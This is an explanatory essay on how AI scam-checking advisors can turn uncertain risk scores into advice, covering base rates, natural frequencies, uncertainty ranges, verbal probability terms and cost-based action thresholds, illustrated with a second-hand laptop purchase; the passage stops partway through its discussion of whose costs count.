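# How AI advisors should turn uncertain risk scores into advice for laypeople

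## What a risk score tells a layperson, and what it leaves out

An AI advisor is an AI system that tells a person what to do about a possible risk. It may be a general chatbot or a feature in a banking app or phone. People now ask these systems many questions about scams, which the systems can seldom answer with certainty. Instead, an advisor has a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a message, caller or payment is to be a scam. The person who asked must decide whether to pay or respond to the caller without being able to see what the score is based on.

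Suppose a buyer finds a second-hand laptop on social media for £800, which is cheap for that model. The seller asks for a bank transfer. Before sending the money, the buyer describes the deal to an AI advisor and asks whether it is a scam.

If the sale is a scam, it is a purchase scam, the most common type in Britain, in which the victim pays in advance for goods that never arrive. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the records of British banks, lists 175,809 such cases in 2025, with an average loss of £671. They made up 71% of all cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which fraudsters trick victims into sending the money themselves. The typical fake seller offers a phone, computer or car at a low price, persuades the buyer to pay by bank transfer instead of the platform's secure payment option, and then disappears. The buyer's question is hard because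 many honest people also price a laptop to sell quickly and prefer a bank transfer.

### Where the number comes from

A bank builds its score from payment data. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), describes how banks monitor transactions, profile each customer's risk and buy scoring tools from outside firms. Some banks have moved away from simple limits on the amount and now consider the likely type of scam, the amount and the customer together. Broadly, a payment scores high when it is unusual for the person making it.

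Such a system has little information for judging the £800 transfer, because the account holder really is the one paying and a bank transfer carries less data than a card payment. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that purchase scams and single small payments are especially hard to pick out, and one firm described prevention in these cases as "almost non-existent". Delesalle and Davey (2026), in *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor*, report on a pilot with Open Banking payments, which an outside firm starts from the customer's bank account. In the pilot, these firms sent banks extra data, such as the purpose of the payment and whether the firm had a contract with the merchant. The results indicated that the extra data helps to identify fraud and also reduces suspicion of genuine payments.

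A chatbot normally has none of this data and works from whatever the buyer gives it. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* suggests pasting in the suspicious message, uploading a screenshot or describing the call, then asking whether it looks like a scam. The warning signs in the training video behind OpenAI's *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online* (2025) are urgent language, secrecy and suspicious links. The company describes ChatGPT as a "second pair of eyes" that does not replace the user's own judgment. If the buyer presses for a percentage, the model will usually produce one, but its error rate is unknown unless the developer has tested such percentages against real outcomes.

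The fraudster also controls the text of the deal. The PSR's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* describes fake sellers who pose as trusted brands, copy the look of a legitimate transaction and fill the product description with convincing detail. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test in which the firm Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. Podqi didn't ask the chatbots to judge a particular seller, so the test doesn't measure how well they check for scams, but it shows that they can miss a fake shop when nobody has mentioned risk.

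### How often a flag is right

Banks and apps often turn the score into a flag, an alert that appears when the score passes a set level. A flag on something legitimate is a false alarm, and a scam that isn't flagged is a miss. Lowering the level catches more scams but also causes more false alarms.

How much the buyer should believe a flag depends on both kinds of error and on the easily forgotten base rate, which is the share of all cases that are scams.

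Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are scams, and a detector catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments. It flags 900 scams, misses 100, and flags 9,990 legitimate payments. About 8% of the 10,890 flagged payments are therefore scams. This percentage is called the positive predictive value. The bank could truthfully advertise that its detector catches 90% of scams, even though about 11 of every 12 payments it flags are legitimate.

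In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of scams that the detector catches and *f* the share of legitimate payments that it wrongly flags, then

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

This is easier to see in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a scam by *s*/*f*, which is 90 for this detector, so odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. A factor of 90 is strong evidence, but the flag is still probably wrong because the starting odds were so low.

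A flag on a real bank transfer is less likely to be right. Frontier Economics found 90 scam payments in every million Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfers, between October 2024 and September 2025, down from 122 in April to December 2023. In a million such payments, the same detector would correctly flag 81 scams and wrongly flag 9,999 legitimate payments, so about 0.8% of flags, or one in 124, would be right. Frontier's count includes only scams that victims reported within three months, which covered 84% of reported scam payments in 2023. Correcting for that raises the share of right flags to just under 1%, and even if half of all scam payments were never reported, it would stay below 2%.

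The detector in the example is hypothetical, and its 90% detection rate looks generous. One large payment firm told Frontier Economics that in 2025 it detected 53% of scam losses by value before the payment went through. The firms supplied no comparable false-alarm rates, but a rate of 1% on every transfer is unlikely to be realistic. The evaluation's figures imply roughly 385 million Faster Payments a month, so a 1% rate would produce nearly four million false alarms a month, which could affect people's willingness to heed later warnings. For half of its flags to be right, a detector that catches 90% of scams could wrongly flag only about one in 12,300 legitimate payments.

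The base rate also depends heavily on which payments are counted. In the PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026), which covers transfers before 7 October 2024, the rate ranges from 30 scams per million payments sent by customers of the bank AIB to 131 per million at Starling. The rate varies far more among receiving firms, and at Guavapay, a small payment firm and an extreme outlier, nearly 11% of incoming payments were scams. The table applies the same imaginary detector to a million payments from each group.

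| Payments | Scams per million | True flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| All Faster Payments (Frontier Economics) | 90 | 81 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Sent from AIB (PSR) | 30 | 27 | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| Sent from Starling (PSR) | 131 | 118 | 9,999 | 1.2% |
| Open Banking, APP fraud only, early 2026 (Delesalle and Davey) | 170 | 153 | 9,998 | 1.5% |
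| Received by Guavapay (PSR) | 109,744 | 98,770 | 8,903 | 92% |

The buyer's £800 transfer fits none of these rows. It is a first transfer to a stranger selling a cheap laptop, and scams are presumably much more common among such transfers than among rent, bills and money for relatives. The national rate does not show how much more common. Scams are probably more common still among transfers that people ask an advisor about, since many ask because something already bothered them. If one such question in ten concerned a real scam, a flag from the same detector would be right 91% of the time. The same evidence about this seller can therefore give a probability under 1% or over 90%, depending on which cases the advisor treats as comparable. A layperson who hears only "8%" cannot tell which comparison produced it.

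### What else is missing from it

A stated probability is useful only if it is at least somewhat calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the event happens. If an advisor scores a group of payments at 8%, about eight in a hundred of them should turn out to be scams. But calibration alone does not make a score useful. An advisor that scored every Faster Payment at 0.009% would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone tell which payments are scams.

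Banks need to know the outcomes of payments to check calibration, but this information arrives late and incomplete. Frontier Economics cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. In a survey from January 2025, only 51% of APP fraud victims had tried to get their money back. The bank's records show an unreported fraud as a legitimate payment, so a model trained on those records will score similar payments too low. The buyer has even less evidence, because a single payment can't show whether the 8% score was right, whether or not the laptop arrives.

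The score also estimates a narrower risk than the one the buyer cares about. A seller who ships a broken laptop has cost the buyer £800 but may not have committed fraud. Frontier Economics reports that for every 100 confirmed APP scams, banks reject seven other claims as civil disputes, which are disagreements over the quality, delivery or terms of a purchase. Buyers who ask "Is this a scam?" often want to know whether their money is safe, but a low score means only that a scam is unlikely.

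The score also leaves out what happens after a loss. UK Finance reports that British victims of purchase scams got back 78% of the money they lost in 2025. In the United States, Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) found that 66% of scam victims recovered nothing. The same 8% therefore means quite different prospects for buyers in the two countries, or for a buyer who can spare £800 and one who can't.

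### Why the buyer cannot check the score

Most people's judgment of scams seems too weak to correct a bad risk score. CommBank's *Why scams still succeed* (2026) reports a survey and experiment that the Australian bank's behavioural scientists ran in January 2026 with 3,157 Australians. Participants judged which mock investment adverts were scams and were right 62% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random. They were better at noticing urgency or unrealistic returns than subtler cues, such as a promise of "guaranteed" returns or unusually personal support. They were also less confident about the genuine adverts than the fake ones.

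A judgment that is right 62% of the time is weak evidence. If people were equally accurate on fake and genuine adverts, a typical participant's verdict of "scam" would multiply the odds of a scam by about 1.6, compared with 90 for the detector's flag. Suppose the buyer has a flag that is right 8% of the time, and the buyer's hunch and the detector err independently. A bad feeling about the seller then raises the probability of a scam to about 13%, and a good feeling lowers it to about 5%. These figures are only a rough guide to the buyer's case, because the participants judged investment adverts rather than a listing for a laptop.

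The survey half of the study asked people about scams they had encountered. Among victims, 30% had suspected a scam and gone ahead anyway, and 56% said the scam worked because it looked legitimate. Before they realised what had happened, 87% had made no independent check. An independent check tests the claim through a channel the possible scammer does not control, such as calling the number on a bank card. Many had thought a check unnecessary, or had not known how or where to make one. Victims answered in hindsight, so they may remember more suspicion than they felt. Even so, the 30% matter for the design of advice, because someone who already suspects a scam and goes ahead anyway will not learn much from an advisor that reports a moderate chance of one.

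Most participants who had avoided a scam had also suspected something. Unlike the victims, they acted on their suspicion, most often because they spotted red flags, remembered a warning or took steps to verify the request.

### How many people ask

Questions like the buyer's are already common. In late September 2025, Jack Stubbs, a threat investigator at OpenAI, estimated that people worldwide send ChatGPT around 15 million scam-check messages a month. The figure covers only ChatGPT, and one check can take several messages, so it doesn't count people or scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them.

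OpenAI quotes a poll of 1,034 US adults from the same month, in which 36% had used AI to help spot a scam. Among older Americans, who worried more about scams, the share was 16%, but 64% said they would be likely to use a simple free tool. The potential demand is large. In Gallup's survey, 41% of US adults reported being targeted by scams every day, and about 6%, or 15 million people, fell victim to one in 2025. Of those scams, 17% began with a purchase on a website.

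### Four views of what to do with the number

The advisor still has to respond to the buyer, and there are four main views on how. On the first, it should state the probability and how uncertain it is, then leave the choice to the buyer. On the second, it should recommend an action, such as refusing to pay by transfer, whenever the probability passes the action threshold, the point above which that action has a lower expected cost than the alternative. On the third, it should point the buyer to an independent check, so that the decision rests on something better than the score or a hunch. The fourth view is the most forceful and applies where the advisor is part of a bank or payment app. On this view, the system should delay or block the £800 payment if the score is high enough.

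## The case for stating the probability and leaving the choice to the person

Suppose the advisor estimates an 8% chance that the laptop sale is a scam. On the first view, it should tell the buyer that figure and let them decide. This view comes from research on risk communication, the study of how to explain risks to non-experts. The field's best-known researchers include the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Baruch Fischhoff and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Most of the field's evidence comes from medicine, climate science and official statistics, so applying it to scams requires some extrapolation.

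The main argument is that the decision depends not only on the probability but also on what the buyer stands to gain or lose, which the buyer already knows and the advisor would have to ask about. Suppose an £800 sale has an 8% chance of being a scam. A buyer whose next-best option costs £1,000 saves £200 if the sale is honest. Over many such sales, the average saving would be £184 (92% of £200) and the average loss £64 (8% of £800), so the risk is worth taking. A buyer who could get the same model from a shop for £830 would save only about £28 on average, and should refuse. If buyers could count on recovering 78% of their money, the average that British banks return in purchase scams, the average loss would fall to £14 and the second buyer should accept too. Someone who needs the £800 for rent might refuse in every case.

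The buyer may also know something about the seller. If a friend bought from the same person last month without trouble, the buyer can adjust a stated risk of 8% downwards, but a buyer told only "don't pay" cannot tell whether the advisor meant 8% or 80%. A bank that refunds victims also has its own reason to discourage a doubtful payment, even one that the buyer would sensibly make. Outsiders can compare a bank's stated probabilities with what later happened, which is much harder to do with instructions. There is therefore a strong case that stating the probability protects autonomy, a person's ability to decide by their own values with a true picture of the situation.

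All of this assumes that the buyer understands the number.

### Counting cases

The field's best-known method is natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts that keep track of groups within groups. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage made the case for them in the 1990s with a problem about breast screening, which *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* restates. Of 10,000 women who attend screening, 100 have cancer. Of those, 80 test positive, as do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. These counts make it easy to calculate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer, which is 80 out of 1,030, or 7.8%.

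The earlier detector example was already in this form. Scaled down to 10,000 payments, it gives 9 correct flags and about 100 false alarms. The buyer can add a second clue, a gut feeling about the seller. If that feeling is right 62% of the time, the buyer would be suspicious of about 6 of the 9 scams and 38 of the 100 honest sales. That leaves about 6 scams among 44 suspicious cases, close to the 13% calculated earlier from the odds.

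People do better with counts than with percentages, though most still get the answer wrong. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which about 4% of people solved such problems in percentages and 24% in natural frequencies. *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* (Brase, Vasserman and Hsu, 2017) reports a study closer to the buyer's situation. It gave 274 American undergraduates a problem about warnings of one of four dangers: unsafe websites, credit card fraud, illness or assault. In every version, 2 cases in 100 were dangerous, and the warning appeared in both of those and in 8 of the 98 safe ones, so 2 in 10 warnings were correct. Only 7.4% of the students who saw percentages got this answer, compared with 21.7% of those who saw counts. Almost a quarter of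 the percentage group just repeated the base rate of 2%, compared with 3.6% of the counts group.

Researchers disagree about why people reason better with counts than with percentages. Gigerenzer argues that people evolved to learn from events they could count, so the mind handles counts more easily. The rival "nested sets" account holds that counts help only because they let readers see which group is part of which. If so, a good diagram should work as well. Whichever explanation is right, some people still fail when given counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people converted the counts back into probabilities and then failed to solve the problem.

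The first serious objection is that the people who most need help may gain least from the format. Fenwick and colleagues report that numeracy, or skill with numbers, predicts who solves these problems. Training helps, but people won't stop to take a course while they are buying a laptop.

I think the objection is weaker than it looks, because the advisor can do the arithmetic.

 The buyer never has to combine three numbers, only to understand one: about 8 in 100.

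The famous results on natural frequencies do not apply to a single number, however. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), a review of health studies, keeps the term "natural frequencies" for full sets of counts like the screening problem and treats "8 in 100" as a plain rate. It found mixed evidence on whether people read or remember rates better than percentages. The companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), found strong evidence that a risk seems about equally large as a rate or a percentage. It also found that the risk seems larger as "1 in 12", so an advisor meant only to inform should avoid that form.

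### Payments like which ones?

The better reason to write "8 of 100 payments like this one" is that it makes the advisor decide what "like this one" means. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it leaves out the comparison class, the group that the figure describes. Leaving it out matters even more for scams, since the probability of a scam given the same flag can be under 1% or over 90% depending on the class.

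The table shows the £800 payment in each format. The range assumes the bank has records of only 100 comparable payments, 8 of which were scams. By a standard statistical formula, the true rate could then plausibly lie from about 4% to 15%. With 10,000 comparable payments, the range would shrink to 7.5% to 8.5%.

| Format | What the buyer reads |
| --- | --- |
| Bare percentage | There is an 8% chance that this is a scam. |
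| Rate with a comparison class | Of 100 flagged first payments to private sellers of electronics, about 8 were scams and 92 were not. |
| Natural frequencies | Of 10,000 payments, 10 are scams, and we flag 9 of them. We also flag about 100 honest payments. So about 9 of every 109 flags are right. |
| Range | Our best estimate is 8 in 100, but it could be anywhere from 4 to 15. |
| Word with number | This is very unlikely to be a scam (about 8 in 100). |

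A bank could fill in the second row from its records. A chatbot usually has none, so if it wrote "8 of 100 payments like this one" it would be presenting a guess as a count. An honest chatbot would say that the figure is a judgment based on the buyer's description.

### Icon arrays

An icon array shows the same rate as a picture, usually of 100 small figures with some filled in. The buyer's would look like this:

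```
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
```

Icon arrays are the best answer to the objection about numeracy. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, showing an icon array alongside the numbers substantially improves understanding, even among people with very low numeracy, and the benefit lasts. Participants in the *Too Worried to Judge* experiment also rated medical risks as easier to understand when shown as icons than as written frequencies.

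Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people judge a risk to be larger when they see only the filled icons without the empty ones, and smaller when they see the whole array instead of a number. A bank that wanted to scare the buyer could show eight red figures and leave out the other 92 without stating anything false. Wording can have a similar effect. In about half of the findings on bad outcomes, people thought the risk was larger when they read the chance of harm than when they read the chance of escaping it, and the other findings showed no difference. This is a problem for the view that the advisor should just supply the facts, because every format may influence people's judgment a little. Giving both counts, 8 scams and 92 honest sales, at least reduces that influence.

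### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

An advisor that gives a range admits that it doesn't know the exact risk, and many experts fear that such admissions make people stop listening. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

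In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third saw the estimate with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range (not a significant difference) and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the report's writers was almost the same with the range as without it, but fell from 4.55 to 4.19 with the vague sentence.

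In the four experiments combined, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The pattern held for migration figures, a contested subject, whatever people thought of immigration beforehand. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the 3.9% rate thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

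*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic, with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught the virus needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range did not significantly reduce trust even when the figure was a forecast of deaths. Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in either study, so an advisor should give a range because it is true, without expecting it to increase the buyer's trust.

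These results are encouraging for the laptop case, but they concern official statistics that people read once, with none of their own money at stake. Some readers may also react badly to a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, an earlier review, describes small focus groups in which less-educated women found a range around a screening benefit confusing and trusted the information less. It is also unclear whether people use the width of a range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled it, readers thought the figure was about equally uncertain. The buyer may therefore think "4 to 15" and "7.5 to 8.5" are equally uncertain, although the second rests on a hundred times as much data.

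### Why words are a weak substitute

People disagree widely about what words like "unlikely" mean, and most don't realise it. Yet many advisors would rather say that a scam is "unlikely" than give a number.

The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attach fixed meanings to probability words. "Very likely" means over 90%, for example, and "very unlikely" under 10%. To test how people interpret these words, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from a report, some slightly altered, and estimate the probability that the authors had in mind (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). One group saw only the sentences. Another could consult the IPCC's table of meanings at any time. A third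 saw the official numerical range beside each probability word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

When the text gave no ranges, 53% of the estimates fell outside the official meaning, even though half of these readers had the table. The share was 41% when the text included ranges. The errors were towards the middle of the scale, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

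On the IPCC's scale, the buyer's 8% is "very unlikely". The median volunteer who saw that phrase without a range took it to mean 33%, four times the buyer's risk. With a range beside it, the median fell to 17%, still double the risk. One of the three sentences that used the phrase contained a double negative, which may have inflated both figures. But the general pattern held up in a later study by Budescu's team, which Fordham University describes as having more than 11,000 participants in 24 countries. Most of them read "very likely" as around 70%. For the most extreme words, adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings.

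Experts are no more consistent. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and suggests that some may consider even a 10% chance of an avalanche high. Scams are so rare among all payments that a fraud analyst could likewise honestly call an 8% chance "high risk", while the IPCC's scale makes it "very unlikely". A buyer would probably act differently depending on which phrase they heard. Language models also make errors. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) found that nine models often chose words that matched the underlying probabilities poorly.

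Budescu and colleagues recommend always giving the word and the number together, with a range as wide as the evidence requires. For the buyer, that means "very unlikely to be a scam (4 to 15 in 100, most likely about 8)". Leaving out the word would be even better, because 15 in 100 is too high to count as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

### When the buyer doesn't know what risk is acceptable

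A buyer can understand all of this and still not know whether 8% is a lot or what to do about it. IHA's *Why Are You Giving Me This Number?* reports a talk in which Brian Zikmund-Fisher, who studies how patients understand health data, described the "harm anchor", the point at which something needs to happen. A patient who doesn't know where that point lies may learn nothing useful from an accurate test result. By the talk's reasoning, the duty to be transparent doesn't excuse giving people numbers they can't use.

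Defenders of the first view can reply that the advisor should add context, such as that 8% is almost 900 times the rate for an ordinary Faster Payment, or that the average loss on such a deal is £64, less than a tenth of the price. Both statements are true, but the first would probably alarm the buyer and the second would probably reassure them. If the advisor gives only one, it partly makes the choice for the buyer, and if it gives both, the buyer is roughly where they started.

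Stating the probability and leaving the choice to the person works best for people who already know roughly how much risk they would accept, such as a trader who buys used laptops every week. Most people who ask an advisor about a single payment have never had to set such a limit. It is also unclear whether numbers change what people do, because Ancker and colleagues found far more evidence about how large a risk seems to people than about how they then behave.

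## The case for recommending an action

On the second view, the advisor should tell the buyer whether to pay, walk away or find out more first. It should base that advice on the harm from each possible mistake, whether paying a fraudster or turning down an honest seller.

### Where the rule comes from

Weather forecasters were the first to work out how likely a harm must be to justify acting. Suppose a fruit grower can pay *C* to protect an orchard from frost, and would lose *L* if frost struck the unprotected crop. Going without protection costs *pL* on average, where *p* is the probability of frost, so the grower should protect the crop whenever *p* is above *C*/*L*. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published on this "cost-loss" model from the 1960s to the 1990s, though Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces it to a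 1950 paper by Thompson and finds a similar model in work by Ångström from 1922. In Murphy's view, forecasts "possess no intrinsic value in an economic sense" and gain value only by changing what people do.

The rule can justify warnings that usually turn out to be wrong. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who answer the boy's cry each lose an hour's work worth $10, for a total cost of $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, for a total loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as nine in ten of his cries could be false alarms.

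Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the probabilities at which a doctor's decision should change. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the basic threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment and the harm is what a healthy one suffers. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. A 10% threshold is also commonly recommended for surgery on tumours that may be malignant. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), this means accepting up to nine operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.

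Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, brought the idea to machine learning. Standard programs for sorting cases into two classes pick the more probable one, in effect using a threshold of 50%. That makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad. Elkan advises having the program estimate the probability and then choose the action with the lower expected cost. A bank can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

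### Pay or walk away

Suppose the buyer's next-best option is the same laptop from a shop for £950. Each action can then go wrong in one way.

| | If it is a scam | If the seller is honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Lose £800 | No loss |
| Walk away | No loss | Pay £150 more elsewhere |

Let *p* be the probability of a scam, *L* the loss from paying a scam and *B* the loss from dropping a legitimate payment. Paying costs *pL* on average, and walking away costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Walking away is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

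*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The action threshold for the laptop is therefore 150/950, or about 16%. At a risk of 8%, paying costs £64 on average and walking away costs £138, so an advisor with only these two options should tell the buyer to go ahead. A threshold of 16% also means the buyer should be willing to turn down about five honest sellers to avoid one fraudster.

The formula differs slightly from the fruit grower's because a grower pays for protection whether or not frost comes, while a buyer who walks away from a fraudster loses nothing. If walking away cost £150 whether or not the seller was a fraudster, the threshold would be 150/800, or 19%.

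*B* is easy to get wrong because, as Elkan warns, people often measure the costs in such a table from different starting points. A designer might count the whole £950 spent in the shop as the cost of walking away, forgetting that the buyer would otherwise have spent £800 on the same thing. The threshold would then be 54%, and the advisor would tell people to make payments that were more likely than not to be honest but far too risky.

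### Check first

The buyer's third option is to make an independent check before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer included a similar option for doctors, who can order a test, and derived two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a reassuring result would not justify withholding treatment. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result.

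Suppose a check costs the buyer £5 in effort, catches 90% of scams and never flags an honest seller. If the buyer checks first and pays when nothing wrong is found, their total expected cost is £5 plus a tenth of the expected loss from paying without checking.

| Action | Average cost | At 8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | 800*p* | £64.00 |
| Check first | 5 + 80*p* | £11.40 |
| Walk away | 150(1 − *p*) | £138.00 |

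The expected cost is 800*p* for paying, 5 + 80*p* for checking, and 150(1 − *p*) for walking away. Checking is cheapest when *p* is between about 0.7% and 63%, so the buyer should check anywhere in that range, and the 16% threshold between paying and walking away no longer matters.

A less reliable check lowers the upper limit much more than it raises the lower one. If the check catches only half of scams, checking costs 5 + 400*p* and is the best choice from about 1.3% to 26%. Even a poor check is worth £5 at low probabilities because so much money is at stake. But at 40%, a buyer who relied on it would still have a one in five chance of missing a scam, and should walk away.

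In general, if a check costs *k* and catches a share *d* of scams, it is the best choice between

*k* / (*dL*) and (*B* − *k*) / (*B* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

The lower limit does not depend on *B*, so to choose between paying and checking, the advisor needs to know only how much the buyer could lose and how good the check is.

Real checks also fail some honest sellers. If one in ten failed and the buyer walked away from them, the range would run from about 2.7% to 60%. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that another simplification has the opposite effect and leads to too little testing. Pauker and Kassirer's method treats a test as having fixed error rates, but many tests give results on a scale, and a doctor who already strongly suspects a disease should take a borderline result more seriously than one who doesn't. A buyer can adjust in the same way. If the seller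 agrees to show the laptop in person but keeps changing the date, a buyer who began at 40% should treat that as a failed check, while one who began at 1% might wait.

### One score, different advice

The same 8% can justify all three actions. The table uses the same £5 check, which catches 90% of scams, for five payments.

| Payment | *L* | *B* | With no check, stop above | Check between | Best choice at 8% |
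| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop, £950 in a shop | £800 | £150 | 16% | 0.7% and 63% | Check |
| Laptop, £830 in a shop | £800 | £30 | 3.6% | 0.7% and 23% | Check |
| Laptop, £950 in a shop, 78% refund if scammed | £176 | £150 | 46% | 3.2% and 87% | Check |
| Used textbook, £25 new | £20 | £5 | 20% | Never | Pay |
| House deposit, where a day's delay costs £100 | £20,000 | £100 | 0.5% | 0.03% and 4.5% | Stop |

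The textbook isn't worth checking at any probability of a scam, because the £5 of effort is more than the check could save. For the house deposit, a check that misses one scam in ten would still leave an average loss of £160 if the probability of a scam is 8%, so the buyer should hold the money for a day and confirm the details in person.

The amounts in the table also leave out how much each person minds a loss. Wilks gives the example of a person who would prefer a certain $1,000 to a coin toss for $2,000. Similarly, a buyer who needs the £800 for rent would mind losing it more than the sum alone suggests. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. If a buyer minds losing £1 to a fraudster as much as overspending £3 in a shop, the threshold falls from 16% to 5.9%. Without a check, that buyer should walk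 away at a risk of 8%.

Many scam detectors attach labels directly to risk scores. In *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams*, Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained language models small enough to run on a phone to rate the scam risk of a conversation with an older person from 0 to 10 after each exchange. A score of 4 means "Uncertain", 5 "Suspicious", 6 "High Risk" and 10 "Confirmed Scam". The models also produce a safety recommendation. The scores reflect the strength of the evidence of fraud but not the consequences of acting on it. An "Uncertain" rating may justify holding a £20,000 transfer but not giving up a £20 one.

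The labels also hide errors that could change the advice. On 40 test conversations, the best model was off by 1.56 points on average. Its score was within one point of the correct one in 24 conversations and off by five or more points in five. Ghafariasl and colleagues treat a one-point error as close to correct because neighbouring labels mean similar things. That is reasonable for describing evidence, but a one-point error can determine whether someone pays or stops.

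A developer could convert such scores into probabilities by counting how often conversations with each score turned out to be scams, and then apply the costs. The share of scams among those conversations would need to be realistic, but Ghafariasl and colleagues built their dataset from matched pairs of scam and legitimate conversations. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting probabilities to a different base rate, but it works only if scams and legitimate conversations each look the same in the dataset as in real life. That is doubtful here, because a language model wrote the training conversations.

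Other systems also ignore the size of the payment when they set thresholds. *ORACLE* (2026), which looks for scams in a person's app use, sorts activity into normal, risky and scam, and counts either of the last two as a detection. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, sets thresholds to keep false alarms within a fixed limit. This at least makes developers add up the false alarms. In that benchmark, seven detectors that each had a 10% limit would together have sent 47% of cases for review. But the limit counts a false alarm on a textbook purchase the same as one on a house deposit.

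*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) shows that building the harms of false alarms and misses into an alert is not technically hard. It applies the formula *B*/(*B* + *L*) to security alerts using those harms, and also sends some uncertain alerts just below the threshold to a human. Developers should probably do this arithmetic in ordinary software rather than a language model, because *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that language models hardly changed their decisions when the stated penalty for a mistake rose.

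### Whose costs count

The main objection to recommending an action is that someone has to choose *L* and *B*, and the bank, the AI company and the customer have different reasons for their choices. A recommendation can therefore reflect somebody's interests while looking like a neutral reading of the evidence.

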